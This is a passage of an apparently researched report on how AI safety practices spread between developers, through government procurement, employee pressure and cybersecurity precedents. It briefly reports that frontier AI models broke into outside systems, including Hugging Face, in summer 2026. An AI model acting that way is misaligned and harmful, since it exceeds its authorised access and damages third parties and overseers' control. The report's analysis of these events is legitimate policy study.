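Agencies did not always follow the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 24 agencies and reported in December 2019 that their FedRAMP authorisations had risen from 390 to 926 in two years. But 15 of the agencies said they used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. One used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. A supplier has less reason to pay for an authorisation if agencies will buy without one.

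Cost is also a barrier. In 2024 the same office found that agencies and providers put the cost of an authorisation at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. A large company can spread this over many sales, while a small one may have to pay before it has any government customers. The programme has nonetheless lasted through several changes of administration. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 and told agencies to presume that an existing authorisation is adequate.

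### CMMC and the years of self-attestation

The Defense Department relied on its suppliers' word for much longer. Its contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of weapon parts. A contract clause gave them until the end of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements and made them pass the duty on to subcontractors that handled the same information. Nobody routinely checked whether they complied, and a contractor could also satisfy the clause with a written plan to meet any remaining requirements.

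In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the rules. From late 2020, contractors had to report a self-assessed score between −203 and 110. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors for CyberSheath, 87% had a score below 70, though CyberSheath sells help with compliance and so benefits from making the problem look large. One defence contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant put the true figure at −142 the following year, but the company didn't correct its reported score for almost another year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

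The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it announced in 2019 and rewrote in 2021. Under CMMC, many contractors need a certificate from an accredited assessor before they can win a contract. The department began adding the requirement to contracts in November 2025, at first relying mainly on self-assessment. It scheduled wider use of outside certificates for November 2026 and full coverage for November 2028. It expected more than 76,000 companies to need a certificate, at a cost of about $105,000 every three years for a small company and $118,000 for a larger one. These figures exclude the cost of the security measures, which contractors were supposed to have had since 2017.

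The planned start of routine outside checks therefore comes almost nine years after the original deadline, even though the buyer was by far the most important customer for many of these companies. The requirements were also much more precise than any that exist for frontier AI. An assessor can check whether a company encrypts its laptops, but has no comparable checklist for whether a model is safe to release.

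### What buyers ask of AI suppliers

The table shows the main conditions that AI suppliers face in 2026 and how far those conditions address frontier risks, meaning severe harms such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

| Condition | Main subject | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| White House purchasing memorandum, April 2025 | Government data, ease of switching supplier, monitoring of performance | Little |
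| White House memorandum on "unbiased AI", December 2025 | Accuracy and political neutrality of language models | None |
| Defense Department memorandum, January 2026 | The right to use a model for any lawful purpose | Limits what a developer may forbid |
| EU model clauses, updated March 2025 | Risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight | Little |
| Corporate security questionnaires | Storage of data, training on customers' data, access controls, notice of breaches | Rarely any |
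| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI risks | Only if the company chooses to include them |

The April 2025 memorandum directs agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to seek terms that make it easier to change supplier. In Burnat and Davidson's model, easier switching would lead suppliers to prevent more harm. The December memorandum, which carries out an executive order against "woke AI", requires agencies, among other things, to ask suppliers of language models for documents describing the model and its acceptable uses. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed a clause that would extend to civilian agencies the right to any lawful use.

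The European Commission supports voluntary model clauses that public bodies can attach to an AI contract. The fuller version follows the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. The clauses deal with a single system's effects on people, while the EU's rules on catastrophic risk from general-purpose models are in a different part of the Act.

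Companies usually rely on questionnaires and certificates to check their suppliers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its effects and correct problems. An accredited auditor can certify that the organisation does so. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft has asked for one from some suppliers whose AI has sensitive uses. The standard could spread as security certificates have, since a developer can use one certificate to answer many customers' questions. But the developer decides which risks matter and how much risk to accept, so it could hold a certificate without testing whether its model helps with weapons.

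Most buyers have little reason to ask about frontier risks, since the harm would fall mainly on other people. Governments are the exception, because they are responsible for public safety. A government could buy only from developers that publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. The US government obtained a promise of outside audits through the White House Accord, but did not make it a condition of buying.

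### The Defense Department and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

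On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company that worked with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

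The department mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself. Officials also said that in December Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called it in real time, which they saw as a demand for a role in operations. They doubted whether Claude would be reliable in a crisis. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president.

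Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It had no way to see, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and it told the department that it did not object to the operation in question. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public criticism. It pointed out that the department had granted it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had not called it a risk until the argument became public.

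The department's argument about who should decide supports buying from another supplier, and nobody disputes that it may do so. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes military uniforms from using Claude for its accounting. The argument about reliability is more serious, because the military needs new versions of a model and the developer shapes each one in training. But that is true of every AI supplier, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

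### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the orders of February 27 and the designation under the older law were unlawful retaliation for speech. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and it did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth finalised the designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The final order permanently blocks these measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

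On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority read the law as requiring no bad motive and said that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to correct it.

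The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that Anthropic was punished for its public criticism. The appeals court found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

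Both rulings stand for now. The military and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems, but the wider ban on dealing with Anthropic is not in effect. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

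### How rivals responded

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Press reports that month said xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract permitted all lawful purposes but also reflected its opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence that humans be responsible for the use of force. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

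Both companies had a commercial interest in their version of events. If OpenAI's contract forbids anything that the law allows, the department accepted from one supplier much of what it had punished another for requesting. Otherwise, a supplier with weaker limits replaced one with stronger limits, as expected in a race to the bottom.

Several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic against the department, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Both companies have reason to worry about the precedent. Henderson warned that whichever supplier replaces Anthropic will have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

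### Can a buyer push safety terms out as readily as in?

In the formula, a buyer can discourage a safety practice as easily as encourage it. In the six-developer example, a procurement reward of 1.5 for adopters lowers the tipping point from 4 to 3, while a penalty of 1.5 raises it to 5. With the penalty, universal adoption would last only until one developer dropped the practice, because the remaining five would each lose 1 by continuing.

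In real contracts, removing a safety term may well be easier than adding one. The department could confirm that Anthropic had deleted two restrictions by reading the contract. But confirming that contractors have added 110 security measures takes accredited assessors and years of preparation. Deleting a restriction also requires no new staff or equipment, so a supplier can agree to it quickly.

The threat also put much more revenue at risk than the department's own contract. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the February measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least 20 times as much per year, because the measures affected the department's contractors and frightened other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute. One partner with a contract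 worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A government that wanted to promote a safety practice could in theory use the same threat, but Lin's ruling, if it survives, would prevent it from punishing a supplier's unrelated business without legal authority.

On the other hand, deleting a term from one customer's contract doesn't carry over to other customers the way adding a filter or a test can. Anthropic could have accepted the department's wording for Claude Gov and kept both restrictions for everyone else. The more likely effect is that other developers won't propose such limits.

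The department couldn't make Anthropic give in either. A developer with many other customers can get by without one of them, and the government still wanted what Anthropic sold. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and the department gave itself about six months to remove it. In April, according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. They could do so partly because an injunction had suspended the February measures, so the case doesn't show how long Anthropic would have held out against the full penalty.

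Governments also change what they want more often than suppliers change their products. The Biden administration issued rules for buying AI in October 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them six months later. FedRAMP outlasted such changes partly because agencies found the shared assessments useful and suppliers had already paid for them. No condition on frontier risks has that kind of support yet from buyers or suppliers.

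## Do employees and job candidates spread safety practices between companies?

Frontier developers compete for a limited number of experienced researchers, some of whom care how an employer handles safety. Employees also see things that insurers and customers don't, such as a test that managers cut short to meet a release date. Companies have changed their policies several times after staff protested. Examples of employees spreading a safety practice from one developer to another are harder to find. Google later withdrew the best-known pledge its staff had won.

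### What recruits tell the companies they reject

In November 2026 Amodei described how recruitment can spread a practice. When Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, some candidates choose it over other companies for that reason. Amodei asks these candidates to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

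Amodei's account is plausible, since a company that loses a researcher it wanted has a reason to find out why. But he doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. He also describes only people who accepted Anthropic's offer. Candidates who chose a rival for its pay or computing power may lead companies to conclude that safety practices matter less in recruiting.

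Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may mention a safety practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would lead the rejected companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He thinks the effects are usually good. But a company that adopted a practice because of this mistaken belief might drop it when hiring didn't improve.

Job candidates can read a company's safety framework but can't easily check whether the company follows it, so publishing a framework may help a company recruit almost as much as following one.

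### The first adopter gains the most

Suppose 60 job candidates a year care about a safety practice, and each joins one of six developers. If at least one developer has adopted the practice, the candidates split evenly among the adopters. If none has, they split evenly among all six. The table shows how many more of these candidates a developer hires by adopting the practice.

| Other developers that have adopted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
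|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits if it adopts | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Recruits if it doesn't | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from adopting | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

If each recruit is worth $1 million a year and the practice costs $13 million, four developers adopt it and the last two don't. Recruitment can start adoption without a sponsor because a company stands out most when it is the only adopter. But the reward shrinks as others adopt, the reverse of a network effect, so a practice that relied on recruitment alone might spread through only part of the industry.

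### People who change employers

Researchers can also take a practice with them when they change companies. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where some had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anthropic then used the method to train Claude. It could have learned the basics from what OpenAI had published, but someone who has run a method also knows where it tends to fail. California law makes moving between companies easy by voiding most agreements not to work for a competitor. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its British staff to such agreements for up to a year.

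The venture capital firm SignalFire published some of the best independent data on these moves in its 2025 *State of Talent* report. It estimated that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees two years after hiring them, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1.

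These figures fit Amodei's account, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic was growing quickly, it had many jobs to fill, and its shares were rising in value. SignalFire itself pointed to the company's working culture and to Claude's popularity with programmers. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, though it didn't have the same reputation for putting safety first.

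Surveys show that many researchers worry about AI risk, but they are weak evidence of how people choose employers, because a worried researcher can still take the best-paid job. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe.

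### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google's staff won the best-known concession. The company was helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

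Bloomberg reported that month that nine engineers had gone further and refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. The feature, called an "air gap", isolates computers from outside networks. Google postponed it but later sold an air-gapped version of its cloud service.

Protest spread from Google's staff to Microsoft's, but other employers didn't copy Google's pledge. Palantir, a data analysis company, took on work for Maven. Microsoft's employees protested in 2019 against a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, but their chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the contract and the company kept it.

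Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. The company had also become less tolerant of protest, dismissing about 50 employees in April 2024 over sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

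The pledge lasted less than seven years, so it was never locked in. It cost Google military business that rivals were willing to take, and it depended on employees being ready to protest again. Those employees may also have been a minority in their profession. In a 2020 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most US AI professionals felt positive or neutral about working on Defense Department-funded projects.

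### The right to warn

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people who had worked at Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The thirteen, six of whom signed anonymously, asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

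A month earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms before the letter appeared, so that change was due more to former employees and a journalist than to the letter. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them. In October it added to its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise not to use such clauses in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. This is probably the clearest case of staff pressure at one developer changing a practice at another. But the change spread through public embarrassment rather than recruitment, and the promise was much easier for Anthropic to make than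 a decision to delay a model.

### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

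This modest request helped the statement attract wide support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down or disagreed about the size of the danger. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the statement's authors were "softpedaling" that danger.

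The statement is weak evidence of staff pressuring their employers, because the employers largely agreed with it. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The statement may have been more useful in showing employees and executives what people at other companies thought. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could reduce excess inertia among companies waiting for one another.

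The statement's practical results are harder to identify. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly because of growing concern among staff, while they investigated how their models had broken into outside systems. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, a month after the statement appeared. In November, Amodei made pacing the frontier one of five principles he wanted in US legislation, which suggests that at least one company that had endorsed the idea still supported it.

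### A public resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the statement while at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

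Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

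Within days, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "a great idea" and promised to do the same, as Manton Reece recorded in a blog post also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman's reply is unusually direct evidence of one developer copying another, at least in its promises.

Employees' role is less certain. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe how public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation and grew further when the chief executives called for a slowdown. But the companies were also responding to the break-ins their models had carried out that summer, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. The resignation may have hastened the promises without being the main reason for them.

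### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

By October 1, OpenAI had confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. After they published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI said on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the three had done wrong.

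The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

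Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI has good reason to protect some information, since a careless disclosure could help a thief or an attacker. But the dismissals could slow the spread of safety practices even if they were justified, because developers learn from one another through exchanges like Balesni's work with other companies and Korbak's contact with METR. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

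### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

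Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. An employee who sues over being punished must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

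These protections meet only some of the requests in *A Right to Warn*. They cover a report to the attorney general about a possible catastrophe, but not disclosures to journalists, an evaluator such as METR, or another developer. An engineer outside safety work might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 can help the state discover that a company isn't following its framework, but it does little to help employees share a better practice with a competitor.

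An internal channel also achieves little if managers can ignore it. Barkett and colleagues give the example of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its engineers argued against launching in cold weather the night before the shuttle broke apart in 1986. Managers overruled them, and both sides followed the proper procedures. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and pass them to people outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release a product. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors partly meet this recommendation.

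### Safety-minded staff in one company

If recruits who care about safety all choose the same employer, other developers may face less pressure from their own staff. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. His move strengthened Anthropic's safety research but also removed a senior critic from OpenAI.

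The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that this concentration is real but incomplete. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Anthropic had about 21% of the three companies' combined staff but half of their signatures. But its chief executive had signed, which probably made signing easier for its employees. OpenAI still had 350 signatories, enough to matter if they acted together. Mowshowitz also noted the absence of xAI, where pressure from staff might be most useful.

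The concentration of safety-minded employees at one company can also give that company a reason to keep racing. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. That belief becomes more accurate as safety-minded employees leave the other companies.

### Pay and automation

Leaving a developer on principle can cost an employee a lot of money. Employees who resign usually give up their unvested shares, which they have not yet earned the right to keep. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, which would make a 0.001% stake worth $20 million. But a public listing might also make some employees more willing to resign, because those who can already sell their shares are freer to leave.

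High pay can also undo some of the concentration, because a developer that hires for talent alone may end up with employees who want it to be more careful. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI with exceptionally large offers, and one of the researchers who moved, Shengjia Zhao, became its chief scientist. A year later Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier* and commented that labs were close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

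Automation could weaken employees' position more permanently. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nine engineers could delay Google's air gap feature in 2018 because Google needed people to build it. A company whose models can build such a feature needs fewer engineers to agree to the work, so a threat to resign puts less pressure on it.

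The share of code that a model writes doesn't measure how many people a company can do without, and LinkedIn still listed more than 5,500 Anthropic employees that July. Developers also need people to decide what the models should work on and to check the results. While they do, the few who can do this well may have more influence than before, but they will have fewer colleagues to sign a letter with them.

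## Why did some cybersecurity practices become universal and others stall?

Practices that mainly protect other people have a much longer record in cybersecurity than in AI safety. Browsers now load most web pages over an encrypted connection, and when Google's researchers report flaws to software companies, the companies fix most of them within a deadline that no law imposes. But shops often let their protection of card data lapse between inspections, and many internet providers still let customers send traffic from forged addresses. These results seem to have depended less on how useful each practice was than on who could see whether a company followed it and what they could do if it didn't.

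### Web encryption

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Without it, anyone who controls part of the network between a website and a visitor can read or change the page. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority, which confirms that the site controls its web address. In the early 2010s most certificates cost money, and someone had to install and renew them by hand.

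The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) then set up Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues free certificates and automates the process. According to ISRG's *10 years*, Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015, its 100 millionth in June 2017 and its billionth in 2020. Google also put pressure on sites to encrypt. In August 2014 its search engine began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher, though at first this affected fewer than 1% of searches. In January 2017 its Chrome browser began labelling unencrypted pages "Not Secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

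The encrypted share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). In Firefox it rose less, from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80% in late 2025 (Willison, *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*). Free certificates, browser labels and a change to search ranking all arrived within four years, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed, though the search change probably had the least effect. Free certificates from Let's Encrypt seem to have mattered most to small sites, since *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that less popular domains were especially likely to use them. Many site owners didn't have to decide whether to adopt encryption, because Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites and online shops, built Let's Encrypt into their services. This helped Let's Encrypt issue a million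 certificates in a single day in September 2018.

Browser warnings also became easier to strengthen as more sites adopted encryption. A full warning before each unencrypted page would have interrupted people on every second page when half of all page loads were unencrypted, but on only one page in 50 at 98% encryption. Thompson and colleagues write that this level of adoption made stronger measures possible. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that people could overlook the old label, which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. The penalty for sites that stayed unencrypted therefore grew as those sites became rarer. By contrast, the hiring advantage an AI developer gains from a safety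 practice shrinks as rivals adopt it.

Growth in the share of Chrome traffic that is encrypted has largely stopped since 2020. Most of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Thousands of routers use the same address, so a certificate authority has no single owner to verify. Some large companies had also kept unencrypted links because nobody had paid attention to them. Chrome's engineers contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic before the new warning took effect.

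A site that dropped HTTPS today would show new visitors a warning, so the practice is close to locked in. Browser makers can also raise the minimum standard. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3 that Chrome will stop trusting certificates that depend on one common type of certificate authority key from March 15, 2027. That gives affected sites just over three months to get a new certificate before Chrome starts showing visitors a full-page warning. The change is part of a move to encryption that can resist quantum computers.

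HTTPS spread widely, but it is a narrow practice. It protects the connection to a website, but the website can still be a fraud. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* found many inactive certificates and badly configured sites, as well as early signs that sites distributing malware were using the free certificates.

### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how companies must protect card data. The major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, combined their separate rules into this standard in December 2004. Its 12 main requirements include controlling access to data and regularly testing security systems.

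A shop normally has no contract with Visa. Visa's rules bind the bank that processes the shop's card payments, and the bank writes the standard into its own contract with the shop. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa charges the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the shop. The bank can also stop the shop from taking cards, which few shops could survive. After intruders stole card data from the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected more than $13 million from Genesco's banks. The banks passed the cost on to Genesco, which sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back.

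This power did not produce lasting compliance. Verizon, which sells security assessments, studied whether companies still met the whole standard when an assessor returned. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that 55.4% did in 2016. The figure had fallen to 27.9% by 2019, according to Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*.

These figures make compliance look worse than it was, since most companies were apparently following most of the standard. The 2019 result came from 334 assessments that checked 68,992 controls, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. That is about 200 controls per assessment, and failing one was enough to lose full compliance. In an interview with the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, Chris Novak of Verizon said an average of 13% of requirements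 were unmet in the company's 2017 report.

It is also unclear how much the standard prevents theft. In 2015 Verizon reported that none of the companies whose breaches it had studied was fully compliant when the breach occurred. The council had gone further, arguing that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so any breached company must not have complied. Vijayan (2015) called this argument circular but thought Verizon's finding gave it some support. That support is weak, because investigators search a breached company much more thoroughly than an assessor searches one that hasn't been breached, and few companies could pass such a search on all 200 controls.

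Critics of PCI DSS say it encourages box-ticking, and Novak partly agreed. He said companies were complying without necessarily making their controls more effective, because many lacked the skills to design and maintain them. Most small shops only fill in a questionnaire about themselves, so they could give false answers, as US defence contractors did before CMMC. The card networks' incentives may also explain the lapses. The networks want less fraud, but they earn money on every card payment, so they lose revenue when they cut off a careless shop.

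### Forged addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries the address of its sender, and the sender can write a false one. An attacker can send small requests to thousands of servers under the victim's address, and the servers then flood the victim with much larger replies. One such attack, on the software site GitHub in 2018, reached 1.35 terabits per second.

Under BCP 38, a guideline from 2000, each network should drop outgoing packets whose sender address doesn't belong to it. This filtering protects potential victims elsewhere, but the operator that pays for it remains as exposed to attack as before.

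*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues) analysed tests that volunteers ran from inside thousands of networks. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks let out packets with forged source addresses, and filtering of these packets had not measurably increased in a decade. In 2014 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, began a campaign called MANRS, in which operators publicly commit to filtering and other good practices. Members were no more likely to filter than other operators, so membership was not evidence that an operator had adopted the practice.

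Reminders don't seem to increase adoption. *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 2,320 operators whose networks let forged packets out. Some operators received private messages, and others were contacted by a national security team or through a public mailing list. Some messages compared the operator with its peers. None of the messages significantly increased filtering of forged packets compared with a control group that received nothing. Some operators in the control group fixed the problem anyway, which may be why reminders appeared to work in earlier studies that had no control group.

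Lone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which internet providers quarantined customers whose devices attackers could use against others. About 87% of those customers fixed the problem, although it posed no risk to them and they could easily leave the quarantine. Even a brief loss of service apparently prompted action where persuasion had failed. Nobody routinely cuts off networks that fail to filter, partly because the failure is hard to detect. *SAVing the Internet* points out that a tester needs access from inside the network or from the company that connects it to the rest of the internet.

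Practices can stall even when operators have an incentive to adopt them. A network can also filter incoming packets that falsely claim to come from inside it, and *Source Address Validation* (2023) notes that this protects the network itself. Yet Luckie and colleagues found that at least two thirds of tested networks didn't do it, a worse result than for outgoing packets. Operators surveyed by Lone and colleagues said they lacked the time and expertise to filter. Luckie and colleagues concluded that the remaining networks would probably start only if manufacturers sold equipment with filtering on by default.

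### False routes

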